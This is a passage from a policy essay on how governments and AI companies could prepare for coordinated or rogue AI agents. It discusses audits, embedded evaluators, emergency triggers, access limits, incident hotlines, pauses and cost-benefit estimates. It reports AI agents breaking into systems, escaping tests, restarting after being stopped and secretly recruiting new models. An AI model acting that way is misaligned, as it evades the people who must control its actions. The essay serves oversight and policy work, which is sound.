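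Voluntary audits may not find much. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline. An auditor could also check the wrong thing. In June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but staff let the test continue. To catch that, an auditor would have to check what staff decided to do about alerts.

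In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would place outside evaluators inside every leading company, with roughly the access of an employee. They could watch an incident as it happened, whereas METR arrived after the July attack was over. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

Evaluators with that much access could leak trade secrets or become targets for spies, and few people have the skills to do the work. They might also become too friendly with the companies they evaluate. A legal right of access would reduce that risk, because evaluators wouldn't depend on a company's invitation the way METR did.

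### Models that never leave the company

Most safety rules take effect when a company releases a model, which is too late for these dangers. OpenAI never released the main model behind the July attack, and a rogue deployment would probably begin with a company's newest internal model. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send California regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

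Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally. He would also let the government block either if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but expects bitter disputes over individual decisions because nobody can yet measure these risks well. Officials might block safe research, or approve dangerous research because the company's evidence looked convincing. Lifland still thinks government review is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

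### Planning for an emergency

The research organisation RAND has tested how US leaders might respond to rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four simulated crisis meetings in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computers.

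The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They also wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. The exercise doesn't show how likely such an attack is, because its designers assumed the agents had already spread.

The July incident shows that attribution can be slow even when everyone involved is friendly. OpenAI discovered its agents' role four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. In that time, a government might easily have suspected a foreign state.

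An emergency plan also needs a trigger. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when an incident should set off an emergency response. Part of the difficulty is that people use "loss of control" for very different events. Stix and colleagues separate three degrees:

| Degree | What it means |
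|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, but relatively easy to contain |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, and containment is difficult and perhaps very costly |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction |

The July attack was a deviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by experts from many countries, reserves "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That definition is reasonable for researchers, but a plan triggered only at that point would start too late. Better triggers would be events that staff can observe early, such as model weights leaving the company, agents gaining administrator rights over its computers, or agents restarting after someone has stopped them.

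Someone also needs the authority to act on the trigger. A company can stop its own agents within minutes if it has decided in advance who gives the order. Governments have fewer options. The European Commission can restrict the sale of a model or have the model withdrawn from the market, but this doesn't stop agents running inside a company. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but the governor vetoed it. Amodei's proposed blocking power would require a formal process to prevent arbitrary decisions. An emergency order would have to take effect within hours, so it would need separate rules, including a short expiry date and a review afterwards.

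China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, argues that the US government can promote AI and still prepare for its failures.

Once a dangerous AI has spread around the world, the options are poor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three: a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude nuclear explosion that disables electronics, and specialised AI tools that hunt the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), the study found none of them reliable. The first two would also cut off hospitals, power companies and the people trying to fix the problem.

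*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the latter, it recommends investing early in resilience so that an AI would have fewer systems to attack. Backup communications and power systems that can run without a network would serve this purpose and also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

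### Limiting what agents can reach

Nobody knows exactly which abilities would let an AI escape human control. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend restricting what people can already control: where a company uses an AI, which tools and connections it has, and what it may do with them. An agent that only needs to read a database shouldn't be able to change it. They class AI research as a high-stakes use, along with the military and critical infrastructure.

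These limits would have prevented much of what happened in July. But they also make AI less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect competition to weaken them. They predict that society will eventually give capable AI so much access that any serious malfunction could cause a disaster. They conclude that nearly every path from that point eventually leads to loss of control.

That conclusion depends on whether the danger stays constant. If the chance of disaster is 1% every year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is 63%. If the risk starts at 1% and safety research halves it every year, the total chance of disaster never rises above 2%. Restrictions on access are therefore more valuable if they give researchers time to make AI safer.

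### Warning each other

Companies that use the same suppliers and similar training methods can learn from each other's incidents. If Google had told its rivals in May that its model had escaped from one of Irregular's tests, they could have checked their own tests sooner. Companies may hesitate to warn competitors because doing so reveals their own weaknesses. A government office or industry body could pass on the technical details without naming the company involved.

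Countries need a similar arrangement because one government could mistake another country's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both governments benefit from avoiding a war over an accident, even if they barely trust each other.

A hotline works only if the other side answers and believes the caller. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A state could also blame its own cyberattack on rogue agents. The two countries could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what evidence each would share, such as logs or the addresses of the computers involved, and by practising with small incidents.

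### Slowing down

If safety research can't keep up with AI, companies could build new models more slowly. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack. Anthropic later delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He considers six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

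The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect one model better, which the figure doesn't measure. If its engineers use the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

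Waiting periods may do more. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei suggests a law should start with 60 to 90 days. According to the AI Futures Project's model, a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain.

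A waiting period would also give a company time to test how large groups of the new agents behave before it depends on them. In Ajeya Cotra's scenario, a hidden group survives by recruiting each new model, and a wait would give staff a chance to notice the recruitment. The wait would help less if the new model did other internal work in the meantime, since agents could make contact there too.

To control the pace of AI development over the longer term, Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research, because computing power is easier to measure than safety. But a cap slows careful and careless companies alike, and researchers can partly get around it by finding more efficient methods.

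On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reports that OpenAI would measure ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The measure would also miss coordination between models, because it scores one model at a time.

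### Pauses and bans

Some people want to stop the most advanced work. A statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed it. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

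Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely with enough care. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it.

Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If making it safe takes less time than that, the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project thinks it will take many years, in which case only an international agreement could provide enough time.

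Such an agreement would need inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would limit the size of training runs and track the specialised chips they need. Large data centres are hard to hide, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so the limits would have to keep falling.

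A ban on superintelligence also wouldn't cover every route to a coordinated takeover. The July agents were far from superintelligent, and Holden Karnofsky argues that very large numbers of AI systems about as capable as people could be enough. To cover that route, a treaty would have to limit how many agents a company runs together, or what it lets them control.

### Dividing effort between threats

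Governments and companies have to divide their money and attention between coordinated AI and other dangers. Criminals and terrorists can misuse AI, a small group could use it to seize power, and companies can have bad security. The table gives rough judgements of how some measures would affect each danger.

| Measure | Coordinated AI | Misuse by people | Seizure of power by people | Ordinary security failures |
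|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better security for weights and internal systems | Helps | Helps | Helps against outsiders | Helps |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Helps | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Helps | Helps a little | Helps | Helps |
| Testing agents in large groups | Helps | Little effect | Little effect | Helps a little |
| Emergency power to shut AI down | Helps | Helps | Could make it worse | Helps a little |
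| Releasing weights openly | Mixed | Makes it worse | Helps | Mixed |
| Keeping advanced AI in a few companies | Mixed | Helps | Makes it worse | Mixed |

The first three measures are worthwhile whichever danger one thinks is greatest. Outside evaluators are useful against an especially subtle danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a company's leaders could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them. A rogue group of agents that tampered with training data would be doing much the same thing for itself. An evaluator who checks where training data came from and who changed it could catch either.

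When a company publishes a model's weights, researchers anywhere can study the model, and no small group controls it. But criminals can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies if it turns out to be dangerous. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on how capable the model is, so companies could release weaker models and hold back any that could help with a major attack.

If only a few companies developed AI, governments could inspect them more easily, and the companies would be more likely to keep an agreement to slow down. But their leaders would have enormous power. If most of the world's agents also ran on two or three models, a shared flaw would affect more agents, and independent monitors would be harder to find. A government that wanted few developers would therefore need stronger outside checks on them and would have to require their models to differ.

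### The case for giving coordinated AI little weight

Many experts would spend very little on this threat. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI with familiar methods, and that society should prepare for a wide range of failures instead of planning around superintelligence. They warn that drastic measures, such as restricting AI to a few trusted companies, would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

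The events of 2026 give this view some support. No AI system is known to have tried to gain lasting power over people. The July attack did little damage, and better isolation would have stopped it from happening the way it did. Criminals, meanwhile, already use whatever tools they can get. If resilience and good security protect people against both criminals and AI systems, a government doesn't have to decide how likely a takeover is.

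This is a strong argument for putting general security first, but general security won't provide every defense needed against AI systems that coordinate. A bank's security team doesn't normally ask whether its monitoring software might help an intruder, or whether a thousand of its own programs might share what they learn. Tests of AI systems in groups and monitors based on different models need separate funding, though they cost very little compared with training a new model.

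### When a measure pays for itself

A measure is worth its cost if:

p × r × L > C

A measure breaks even when p = C / (r × L), where p is the yearly chance of the disaster, r is the share of that chance the measure removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the measure's yearly cost.

Suppose a takeover would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. That figure is surely too low, and like the other numbers below, it is invented.

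| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of the risk it removes | Pays if the yearly risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at every leading company | $200 million | 1% | 0.02% |
| A pause in advanced AI development | $1 trillion | 25% | 4% |

Someone who puts the yearly risk at 0.1% should pay for the evaluators, which would return five times their cost, and reject the pause, which would return a fortieth of its cost. The pause would break even at Paul Christiano's September estimate of 4% within a year, though that estimate covers all AI takeovers, not only coordinated ones. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01% would reject both. But if the evaluators also prevented $150 million a year in ordinary security losses, their net cost would fall to $50 million and they would pay for themselves at any risk above 0.005%, so the sceptic should support them too.

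How much of the risk a measure would remove is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, note that the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes remains unclear. The effect of a pause is especially unclear, because a pause removes risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. If development resumes with the same methods and flaws, the pause has only postponed the danger. Before committing to a long pause, a government should know what research it would fund in the meantime and what results would justify resuming development.
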